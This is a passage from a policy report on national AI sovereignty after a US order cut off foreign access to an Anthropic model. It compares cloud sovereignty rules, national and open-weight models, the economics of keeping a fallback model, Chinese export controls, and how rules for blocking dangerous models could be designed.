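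The EU package is the largest of the current attempts. Its headline figures are an additional €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €100 billion for cloud services, AI and very large computing centres, and €2 billion over seven years for open-source software. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that these are mostly targets for total investment. The Commission plans to use public money to attract much more private money, which may not come.

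The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is the part that bears most directly on a cutoff. Member states would have to assess the sovereignty risk of the cloud services they buy for critical public work and sort them into four levels, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. Jahangir (2026) explains in *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* that companies that failed the criteria would lose sensitive contracts.

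Warso and Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the law would more likely preserve the status quo. About 70% of public-sector activities would fall into the lowest level of its assessment. The second level would still admit "sovereign" clouds that involve the big American companies. The third would generally exclude foreign control, but the Commission could later make exceptions for particular countries. The assessment also leaves out hardware, which is the easiest of these weaknesses to defend because a test that no available chip can pass would not help anyone choose. Admitting clouds that involve American companies at the second level is a more serious weakness if the aim is to keep services running after an American order to cut them off.

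Members of the European Parliament were still pressing for more control and more help for European companies on 11 November, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The Act was the EU's main response to the June order, but a week later, five months after that order, it was still a proposal and so offered no protection.

### Hosting foreign models at home

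The quickest form of sovereign AI for a government to buy is a foreign company's technology, run inside the buyer's country. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the products Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments as sovereign AI differ a good deal in who can switch them off.

In the simplest arrangement, the American company runs the cloud and gives the customer extra controls. Microsoft, for example, lets European customers keep their encryption keys outside its systems so that it cannot read their data. This keeps the data confidential but would not keep the service running during a cutoff. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, which suggests that they consider such an order possible.

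Alternatively, a local company can run the American technology. In France, S3NS, majority-owned by the defence company Thales, uses Google's cloud, and the venture Bleu uses Microsoft's. The main purpose is to block American legal demands for data. The local operator could probably keep the service running for a while after a cutoff, but it would stop getting updates and repairs.

Only a system with no link to the supplier is built to survive a cutoff. Governments buy these systems mostly for defence and intelligence, and Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected some of them are.

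Hosting a foreign model on domestic soil does not by itself protect a country from a cutoff. The June order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so Anthropic would have had to switch off a copy of Fable 5 in Frankfurt, as it did with one in Virginia. A supplier can also withdraw without a government order. OpenAI shelved its British Stargate project on its own initiative. By June 2026 it had 18 national partnerships under its "OpenAI for Countries" programme, about half of them involving Stargate data centres.

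Nvidia's offer is different because the customer keeps the equipment. Meinhardt and colleagues found Nvidia's AI factories in 25 countries and put its sovereign AI business at roughly $30 billion, or 14% of revenue. They conclude that the American offerings often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence, partly because switching from Nvidia's chips to a rival's means rewriting a lot of code. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also notes that chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain under American control even where local companies build and run the facilities.

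That finding is right, but reconfigured dependence can still be an improvement. Access to a foreign model can stop at once, so a country that depends on foreign chips instead gains several years. An AI factory running a model whose weights the country holds would have worked normally throughout June. A local data centre running OpenAI's closed models gives almost no protection against an American order, even if it is marketed as sovereign.

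Stanford HAI has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the study's authors consults for Google. These ties make the study's criticism of the companies' products more credible, but they also justify a little more suspicion of its advice that governments accept some dependence on American suppliers.

### Training a national model

The French company Mistral has probably come closest to building a European frontier model. It trained the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 over about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Mistral showed the model to developers, security specialists and government authorities for three weeks while training continued. It then published the weights in late October, according to *Mistral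 releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Mistral's training run used 4,000 chips for two months, or about 5.8 million chip-hours. The published figures for Olmo 3 imply a price of $2 per chip-hour. If Mistral's newer chips cost twice as much, the run cost around $23 million. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each to develop, but that figure covers more than the final run, so the gap is smaller than these two figures suggest. Mistral has about 300 people on its science team. If each costs $300,000 a year, the team costs $90 million a year, about four times as much as the run, so a government that budgets only for chips will leave out the larger expense.

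Large 4 performs well for its price. Mistral reports that it scored 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's code. The best Chinese open-weight model in Mistral's comparison scored 19.3%, and Kimi K3 scored 17.3%. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Large 4 to Kimi K3 64% of the time, but they preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 78% of the time. Two Chinese models also beat Large 4 on an index of defensive security work. Mistral chose which results to publish, and Franzen found that rankings on another coding test change with how each model is set up.

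Large 4 lost 78% of the comparisons, but a programmer may prefer one answer even when both are acceptable, so the loss rate doesn't measure how much of the work Large 4 can do. For someone who has just lost access to Claude, it could probably finish most ordinary jobs acceptably. It would be a poorer substitute on the hardest tasks, which are the reason people pay for frontier models.

Mistral still depends on American-designed chips from Taiwan. An embargo on chips would leave Large 4 running and hold up its successor.

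Other national programmes aim lower, sometimes deliberately:

- **Switzerland.** The Apertus 1.5 models are no match for the frontier, but might be quite adequate for a hospital that summarises records. Because their data and code are public, the Swiss or anyone else could build a successor without the original team.
- **India.** The IT ministry chose a company called Sarvam to build the country's first home-grown foundation model, meaning a general-purpose one that others can adapt. Sarvam trains mainly on Indian data and specialises in voice services in Indian languages. Officials have played down the idea of competing directly with private firms.
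- **South Korea.** The government picked five teams in 2025 and gave them funding, compute and data-centre support. Yet the largest new data centre that Tanner and colleagues mention there, a $5.1 billion project in Ulsan, is a joint venture between the Korean group SK and Amazon.
- **Canada.** The government is making compute easier for start-ups and researchers to get. Cohere, a Toronto company that sells models to businesses and governments, moved in April to acquire the German developer Aleph Alpha, and presents the combined company as an alternative to American suppliers.

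Singapore spent about $52 million on models for Southeast Asian languages, without trying to match frontier models. The spending makes sense if the worry is that foreign models handle Malay or Thai badly, but it would do little for a Singaporean bank whose programmers had lost access to Claude. Governments often cite both language coverage and protection against a cutoff for the same programme, so it helps to ask which foreign service the national model could replace.

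### Specialising to gain bargaining power

A country can also try to make itself too useful to cut off. The Netherlands and Japan make equipment that every advanced chip factory needs, Taiwan makes the chips, and South Korea makes the memory. None of them could build a whole AI industry alone, but each could seriously harm other countries' AI industries by withholding its products.

China has shown that such a position can work. Its restrictions on rare earth exports abruptly affected American industry. China later suspended some of the restrictions, but Tanner and colleagues think it could easily restore them, having seen how well they worked. The United States has since signed minerals agreements with several other countries to reduce its exposure.

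Bargaining power makes a cutoff less likely, while a national model reduces the loss if one happens. If a cutoff would cost a country €5 billion and its leverage halves the yearly chance from 10% to 5%, that leverage saves it €250 million a year on average, even if it has no fallback. But leverage deters officials only if they consider it before they act. The officials who sent Anthropic a letter on a Friday evening, after a day of arguing about a jailbreak, probably didn't consider the leverage the Netherlands has through its lithography machines. Leverage might still have helped foreign governments get the order lifted sooner.

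This strategy also suits very few countries. Most have nothing that the United States would miss quickly, and threatening to withhold what they do export would hurt their own exporters first.

### What the insurance is worth

Suppose that a country expects a 10% chance each year of a cutoff that would cost it €5 billion, and that a national fallback would recover 60% of the loss. The fallback is then worth up to

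0.10 × 0.60 × €5 billion = €300 million a year.

All of these numbers are illustrative. Changing them one at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Yearly spending justified |
|---|---|
| None | €300 million |
| Chance of a cutoff is 2% | €60 million |
| Chance of a cutoff is 20% | €600 million |
| Cutoff costs €1 billion | €60 million |
| Fallback recovers 90% | €450 million |
| Users could recover 50% without it | €50 million |
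| Users could recover 60% without it | Nothing |

The chance of a cutoff is very uncertain. In June, the research firm Gartner said that a government had for the first time blocked an AI model customers were already using, and that it would probably happen again, Axios reported. One event is too little evidence to determine whether the yearly chance is 2% or 20%.

The loss depends heavily on how long the cutoff lasts. If a full year without the models costs €5 billion, and the cost builds up evenly, a nineteen-day cutoff costs about €260 million. The fallback would be worth only €16 million a year against cutoffs of that length.

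The original calculation's most important assumption, addressed in the last two rows, is that the country would recover nothing without the national fallback. That was false in June. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept working, so most customers could switch to another American model the same day. If switching recovers half the loss, a national model that recovers 60% adds only ten percentage points, and its insurance value falls by five sixths.

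A national model is therefore mainly insurance against losing every American model at once. That is much less likely than another order to one company, but it would cost far more. A 1% yearly chance of losing €50 billion would justify the same €300 million if no downloadable foreign model would do the job as well. A government might reasonably pay somewhat more than that to protect hospitals and power grids, just as people pay more for house insurance than they expect to get back.

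Relying on a national model also has a cost if it does everyday work less well than frontier models. Suppose that frontier models are worth €20 billion a year to a country, and that the national model is worth 10% less. Making everyone use the national model every day would cost €2 billion a year, nearly seven times what the insurance is worth. Using the best models on ordinary days and keeping the national one in reserve would be much cheaper. The government should still use the national model for some real work, to check that it works. A model kept in reserve would have too few paying customers to support its developer, so the government would have to pay to keep it ready, as electricity systems pay for reserve power stations.

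The €300 million a year from this calculation could pay for a good deal of model training, but it is far less than the EU's target for data centres, which works out at around €20 billion a year. With the same 10% and 60%, a cutoff would have to cost €333 billion to justify spending that much as insurance. However, the data centres will also earn money in other ways, so the calculation should include only the extra cost of making them European.

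### Duplication and managed interdependence

If each of the EU's 27 members paid for its own training run on the scale of Large 4, the total would be about $620 million. They could pool that money to train a far better model. Tanner and colleagues worry about this kind of duplication, and about public money spent on computers that nobody uses. They want the EU to stop spreading data centres across all its members and to build them where energy is cheap and researchers already work.

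They propose "managed interdependence" instead of self-sufficiency. A government would list its dependencies layer by layer, fix the ones it can, use several suppliers, and require technical standards that make it easy to switch between them. They think applications are the most realistic layer for most countries to control, because chips and frontier models need enormous scale.

This is good advice about costs but a weaker answer to the June order. Using Amazon, Microsoft and Google together protects a customer if one of them fails or raises its prices, but the US government can give orders to all three. Tanner and colleagues acknowledged in February, before anyone had seen a cutoff, that contractual safeguards have limits "under geopolitical stress". In July, Kerry, who helped write the report, responded to the order by urging Washington to rebuild trust with its allies. Washington should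 do that, but foreign customers, such as a hospital in Lyon, can't make it do so.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC donate to Brookings, and the four American companies also support CEPS. All five would lose business if other countries replaced them. But the argument about economies of scale doesn't depend on who funded it, and the figures for Mistral support it.

Interdependence offers better protection when the partners are not all in one country. If Canada, Germany and France jointly paid for a model and each held a copy of the weights, it would cost each of them less than a national model, and no single government could withdraw it. They would still have to agree on who gets the compute when there isn't enough.

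### Capture by national champions

A government that wants a national model usually has to choose a company to build it. Meinhardt and colleagues found that governments back many of the most advanced firms selling sovereign AI by funding them, awarding them public contracts and sometimes naming them the official builders of domestic capacity.

These conditions favor regulatory capture. The company knows far more about the model than the ministry does, and ministers who have announced a national champion will be reluctant to admit that it is falling behind. The champion can then cite national security to ask for more money or for rules that keep foreign models out. Critics accuse closed American developers of wanting the same protection when officials propose to ban Chinese models.

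Several European organisations support the EU's cloud proposal, while those calling it discriminatory are mostly foreign, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. European cloud companies would gain from strict sovereignty levels. That doesn't show capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the public also has an interest in services that an American order can't stop. If Warso and Irion are right that the proposal would leave most of the market as it is, any capture by European companies has been limited.

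If a champion lobbied to make public bodies use its model every day, that would be a more telling sign. Protection against a cutoff requires only that the model be ready, so compulsory daily use would mostly benefit the company.

Governments can reduce the risk by keeping more than one candidate, as South Korea did with its five teams. Warso and Irion recommend that public bodies use several cloud suppliers by default, which would have a similar effect. Governments can also make public funding conditional on getting the weights. Aleph Alpha was a German answer to American dominance until a Canadian company moved to buy it, and the next buyer of a national champion might be American. A ministry that holds the weights could keep running the model after such a sale, but one with only an account would be as exposed as Anthropic's foreign customers were in June.

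## Open-weight models as protection against a foreign cutoff

A government can get a model's weights without paying to train one by downloading weights that someone else has published. On 13 June, the day after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could run it on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser see both releases as responses to the order. Training a model takes longer than that, so probably only the timing and the advertising were responses. Still, both models, once downloaded, would keep working through a foreign cutoff, a protection that Anthropic's foreign customers had just discovered they lacked.

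### What the weights secure

Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded model, so its user can keep running the same version for years, whereas the owner of a closed model can change or retire it.

Holding the weights also lets the user train the model further. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, so neither country had to start from scratch. As the Stimson Center points out, an open model can also run privately and locally, so a hospital could use one without sending patient records to anyone else.

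Open weights are useless without hardware to run them. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December, has 1.1 trillion parameters. According to Gupta, in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, its smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes, and the smallest setup in its instructions is a server with eight Nvidia chips, which sells for $400,000 to $500,000. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Small organisations can use smaller models. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, cites the group's 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

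The user also needs engineers and takes over safety work that the owner of a closed model does for its customers, such as filtering harmful requests, keeping logs and watching for instructions that attackers have hidden in documents. If researchers find a serious flaw in the model, the user has to learn about it and install a fix or a replacement.

Many organisations will avoid this work by renting an open-weight model from a hosting company. Two days after Ergo's release, ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers. Renting makes it easy to change supplier, but the organisation's data goes to the host, and a government can order the host to stop providing the model. For protection against a foreign cutoff, the host should be in the user's country and already have the chips and a copy of the weights.

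### What the licence allows

A downloaded model works whether or not its user obeys the licence. That matters little to a public hospital, which has to obey it.

The most permissive licences impose almost no conditions. GLM-5.2 came with the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. OpenAI released open-weight models under the similar Apache 2.0 licence in 2025, and Amazon could offer them to its customers immediately, even though Microsoft then had exclusive cloud rights to OpenAI's other models, as GeekWire reported. Nvidia's licence for its Nemotron models grants perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free rights, according to Liora. Perpetual rights are valuable to anyone planning a fallback because they are harder for the developer to withdraw later.

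Other licences restrict certain uses or forbid commercial use. A state hospital that also treats private patients might not know whether a non-commercial licence allowed it to use the model.

Ergo's licence is free of charge and lets users run, modify and redistribute the model, provided they follow an acceptable-use policy. But a company that sells Ergo as a service needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its revenue exceeds $20 million, the same threshold as in Kimi K3's licence, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). This requirement should not affect a ministry running Ergo for its own staff, but it probably would affect a national cloud company serving every hospital in the country. The US government might forbid Amazon to sign after a cutoff, so it would be safer for such a company to get the agreement beforehand.

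### How far behind the open models are

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. To measure the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and counted back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

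"Not significantly better" is an easy test to pass. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score on the index itself, the average lag is six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had been on sale for five months by then, scored 153.5. K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on the stricter test, although its score is uncertain enough that it might have been level with Gemini.

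*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a simpler calculation, based on the index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It takes a new open model's score and counts back to the first closed model that scored at least as well. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, and GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. This method gives a shorter lag than Epoch's average partly because it measures on the day an open model comes out, when the lag is smallest, while Epoch's average also includes the days until the next open model.

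The lag is longer for some kinds of work. In October, Epoch estimated it at 6–7 months for cybersecurity, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. AISI had estimated 4–7 months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In joint tests by CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the simulated network attack. The tests did not calculate a lag, but Opus 4.6 was just over five months old at the time, which fits AISI's range. Open models were about seven months behind in Epoch's test of visual and spatial reasoning, which uses photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture.

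Epoch gives two reasons why its general figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models are usually more robust than open models with similar scores. A government planning a fallback should probably assume a lag of at least six months.

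Whether six months matters depends on the task. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth.

### What Ergo gives up

Amazon (2026) kept a set of software tasks from its own businesses out of the training data and tested Ergo on them. Ergo completed 65.4% of the tasks, compared with 85.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task, about a tenth as much as Opus.

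Ergo may not be cheaper for a business that pays people to deal with its failures. It saves about $12.70 per task but fails on 20 more tasks in every hundred, so Opus 5.5 is cheaper overall if each failure costs more than about $64 in staff time. An hour of a programmer's time can easily cost that much. This comparison doesn't apply during a cutoff, when Opus would be unavailable.

The size of the gap varies enormously between tests:

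| Test | Kind of work | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Professional work | 70.0 | 69.5 | 73.3 |
| GDPval-AA | Professional work | 86.2 | 90.8 | 89.0 |
| DeepSWE | Coding, public test | 74.2 | 71.3 | 77.9 |
| AI SWE | Coding, Amazon's private test | 65.4 | 85.3 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | 21.3 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Very long tasks, Amazon's private test | 20.5 | 60.1 | 13.1 |

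Amazon ran most of these tests itself, though the AutomationBench results come from an independent leaderboard. Both open models beat Opus 5.5 on the public coding test and lost badly to it on the private one, which is the pattern Epoch warned about. Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro only on Amazon's own two tests. On the latest Artificial Analysis index, Ergo scores 38 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, according to Gupta. (GLM-5.2's 51 in June must come from an easier version of the index.)

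A council that uses AI to summarise letters, sort complaints or draft replies would lose very little by switching to Ergo. A tax authority replacing decades-old software would notice the difference, because the coding is long and difficult. So would a public laboratory that leaves a model to run analyses for days. A national cybersecurity agency could lose the most, because its opponents may be using a newer model. Small gaps can also matter where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital that wants a model to check prescriptions should compare the candidates on its own past cases, because a general office benchmark doesn't measure how often each model misses a harmful dose.

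### When self-hosting pays

Developers charge by the token, which averages about three quarters of an English word. An organisation that hosts its own model pays a fixed cost *F* each year, mostly for the server and the people who look after it, and a running cost *r* for each million tokens. If an API charges *a* per million, self-hosting becomes cheaper when the number of tokens in a year, in millions, exceeds

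*F* / (*a* − *r*).

If self-hosting has a fixed cost of $600,000 a year and a running cost of $1 per million tokens, and the API charges $5 per million, self-hosting is cheaper above 150 billion tokens a year. An employee who uses 50,000 tokens on each of 220 working days uses 11 million a year, so an organization would need about 13,600 such employees to reach that threshold.

Actual prices differ for input and output. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list gives $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model, since September. Ergo costs $1 and $3 on the same service. If users send three input tokens for every token they get back, the averages are $6 and $1.50. With the fixed and running costs unchanged, the thresholds are:

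| Alternative to self-hosting | Average price per million tokens | Self-hosting pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative API | $5.00 | 150 billion tokens a year |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $6.00 | 120 billion |
| Ergo, rented from Amazon | $1.50 | 1.2 trillion |
| Ergo, from the cheapest host on ModelIndex.ai | $1.35 | 1.7 trillion |

A large organisation can therefore save money by hosting an open model itself instead of using a closed one, if the open model does the job as well. It will rarely save money compared with renting the same open model, so organisations that host their own models are mostly paying for privacy and control. Reaching 1.2 trillion tokens a year takes 38,000 tokens every second, day and night. Most public offices close in the evening, while a hosting company can fill its servers with other customers' work. Gupta cites a test in which running Ergo on a rented eight-chip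 server cost about twice Amazon's price.

#### The cost of keeping a fallback ready

Protection against a cutoff can be expensive even if nobody uses it. The cheapest form, a copy of the weights on a hard drive, costs almost nothing, but its owner would have to find a server just when everyone else who had lost access was looking for one.

A fallback that works the same day needs a server already installed. Suppose a group of hospitals buys one for $450,000 and keeps it for four years, at about $112,000 a year. The group spends another $138,000 a year on part of an engineer's time and on rehearsals, which are necessary because software written around one model often works badly with another. If the yearly chance of a cutoff is 10%, the fallback, at $250,000 a year in total, is worth having only if it would save more than $2.5 million in a cutoff.

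The hospitals can reduce this cost by using the server for ordinary work. If it handled 20 billion tokens a year that would otherwise have gone to Sonnet 5, it would save $5 per million tokens, or $100,000 a year. The fallback would then need to save only $1.5 million in a cutoff.

### Whether new models will keep coming

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that switches from Claude to Kimi may only be changing which foreign government it relies on. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of OpenRouter traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of use among the top models in 2026.

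The risk is different, though, because Beijing could withhold only future models. Without new releases, a model that was six months behind the frontier would be eighteen months behind after a year. That lag would matter to a cybersecurity agency, though perhaps not to a benefits office.

Beijing has been preparing to control those releases. Over the summer, the commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The limits might cover both closed and open models, though perhaps only future ones. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered scheme in which developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file paperwork, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive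 frontier models would stay secret or inside China.

In October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5-3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the rules would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities. Foreign defenders might therefore lose access to new Chinese models first in cybersecurity, where old models are least adequate.

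A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said the controls would not apply to foreigners who use Chinese models through APIs, websites or apps. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to transferring the technology or deploying it on servers abroad. They would therefore restrict the kind of access that a country seeking independence from Beijing needs, since Beijing could cut off an API but not a downloaded copy.

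China's new AI export controls have not stopped much so far. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports that by 22 October both companies had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, and that the same account promised companies could carry on "as usual". A Straits Times column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is making clear that it could close off the supply, but is not doing so.

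Webster gives several reasons why the Chinese government might not restrict open releases. They have spread Chinese technology around the world, attracted investors and staff to Chinese start-ups, and put pressure on American companies' prices. They also suit developers that have too few chips to serve many customers while training the next model. He doubts that fear of domestic dissidents will lead the government to end open releases, because it already watches the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks a growing cyber threat to China's own interests might.

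Companies can also stop publishing weights for their own reasons. Meta was once the best-known publisher of open weights, but it released Muse Spark in April only through an API, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Other models may be late. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reports that chip controls and defences against distillation could delay GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 until 2027, and that Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases could double.

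The best protection against a cutoff is to keep models from several countries. Amazon's comparison includes American, Chinese and French open-weight models. Ergo alone would not give a European government much security, because the US government could forbid Amazon to publish a successor. If the United States, China and France each had a 30% chance of ending open releases within three years, and their decisions were independent, the chance of losing all three sources would be under 3%. In practice it would be higher, because one disastrous misuse of an open model might alarm all three governments. The remaining supplier might also be the weakest. Mistral Large 4 completed 39.4% of the tasks in Amazon's private coding test, compared with 65.4% for Ergo.

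### Safeguards that users can remove

Open models help attackers as well. Mozilla publishes the code for its security fixes before the repaired version of Firefox reaches users. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used these fixes to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. The exploits needed only one click from the victim.

This is a weak objection to using a model that is already public. A tax office that installs GLM-5.3 gives attackers no new capability, because they can download the same file. They also cannot remove the safeguards on the tax office's own copy unless they break into its server. The objection is much stronger against funding a new open model that is better at attacks than any existing one, because nobody can recall it after release. A public funder should test for that ability before publishing the model. If the results are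 bad, it should be prepared to share the weights only with the governments that paid, which would still give them a fallback.

### Who pays for free models

Somebody has to pay for a model that anyone can download. Stout points out that companies have long supplied open-source software for free because it increases demand for something else they sell. Amazon has this motive because it rents out computers. It optimised Ergo for its own chips, according to TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Customers can run the model elsewhere, but The Rundown AI warns that the advertised speeds depend on Amazon's setup. Amazon will probably keep releasing free models as long as they bring in more business than they cost, but the foreign hospitals that rely on them have no say in that decision.

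Start-ups have less to sell alongside their models. Interconnects predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would have funding trouble first, possibly before the end of 2026, and that the effects on their models would appear three to nine months later. In July, Lambert complained that open models had no central economic champion and urged companies such as Microsoft and Meta to release a competitive American open model. Ergo partly meets that need, but it still trails the best Chinese model on most tests.

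Governments could share the cost instead. A training run like Mistral's and a year of its science team would cost about $113 million on the earlier estimates, or roughly $11 million each for ten countries. That is a small sum for a government, but any of the ten could download the model without paying. The members could discourage this by giving only contributors certain benefits, such as computing capacity during a cutoff, help from the engineers and a say in which languages the model is trained on. They should also commit money for several years, because a single release would soon be out of date.

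## Rules that limit dangerous access without favouring incumbents

Sovereign and open-weight models make a cutoff less harmful. Better rules could prevent some unjustified cutoffs and keep safety requirements from shutting out new developers. The useful design choices are which developers a rule covers, who gets early access, who does the testing, and what officials must show before blocking a model.

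### Which developers a rule covers

Most existing rules identify dangerous models by the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, uses the same figure (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Training Olmo 3 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming its chips ran at 40% of their top speed. At Olmo 3's price per operation, reaching the European threshold would cost about $14 million and reaching the American one about $140 million.

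Computation is easy to count, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Moonshot says Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as its predecessor. A developer with the same advantage could use 4 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶, and so fall outside the American rules.

A threshold based on tested capability would cover that developer. It would usually cover the market leader first, so incumbents would find it a poor way to burden rivals. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules of this kind in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule covers it, and the tests are immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in an earlier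 OpenAI blueprint rely on methods that do not yet exist. A workable compromise would use a low compute threshold to decide whose models must take a short test, and the result to decide who has further duties.

Exemptions by size can reduce the burden of fixed compliance costs on small companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A federal draft in June would have exempted those with revenue below $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But a company with very little revenue can still have dangerous technology. Safe Superintelligence, valued at $32 billion according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. The July FRONTIER Act instead tied coverage to spending on AI research and development, which its sponsors said would spare smaller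 innovators, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Small companies should be exempt from paperwork but not from the test for danger, since their models can help an attacker as much as a large company's can.

### Who gets early access and who does the testing

When a model goes to selected users first, published criteria make it harder for a developer or an official to favour friends. Any hospital or security firm that meets the criteria should get access, and any that is refused should learn which criterion it failed. Attackers can also use the criteria to write false applications, so vetting has to include checks that applicants can't prepare for. OpenAI and Anthropic both take applications for their security programmes, but they still decide who qualifies.

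Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims still rely on the developer's own tests or on vendors the developer has selected. A vendor that fails a model may lose the client. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition would rule out a bonus for a pass, but evaluators would still have an incentive to please developers who might hire them again.

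The Federation proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators by lot, a developer couldn't reward a lenient one with more work. Government testers wouldn't depend on clients, but they would be more exposed to political pressure, and they need money. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to ArcaMax. Mistral's science team may cost about the same.

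### What officials must show before blocking a model

Officials published no reasons for the June order against Anthropic. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that informal negotiations ended both that order and the limits on GPT-5.6. A company that has to negotiate for its product has a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials. Written reasons and an appeal would let a judge check whether the danger existed and whether officials had treated rival models the same way. If the reasons would reveal how to carry out an attack, officials could give those details to the judge in secret.

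An appeal can also be too slow. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge before blocking a model. Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. If Anthropic's retests were right, the Amazon report would not have come close to meeting this standard.

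*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety and arguably makes it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. The draft's use of the word "imminent" supports this argument, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen next year is dangerous, but it may be impossible to prove that anyone is about to try. It would be better to let an order take effect at once and lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. In June this would have restored access to Fable 5 only five days sooner, but the government would have had to show a judge its evidence to keep the order in place any longer.

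Longer restrictions need expiry dates, because a head start for defenders loses value as they make repairs. A limit of, say, 13 weeks, renewable on fresh evidence, would fit the security argument well, though officials might sometimes let a useful restriction lapse. The June draft wrongly applied its expiry date to CAISI's authorities, which would have ended after three years. Restrictions under other laws could then have outlasted the authorities of the body best placed to judge whether they were still needed.

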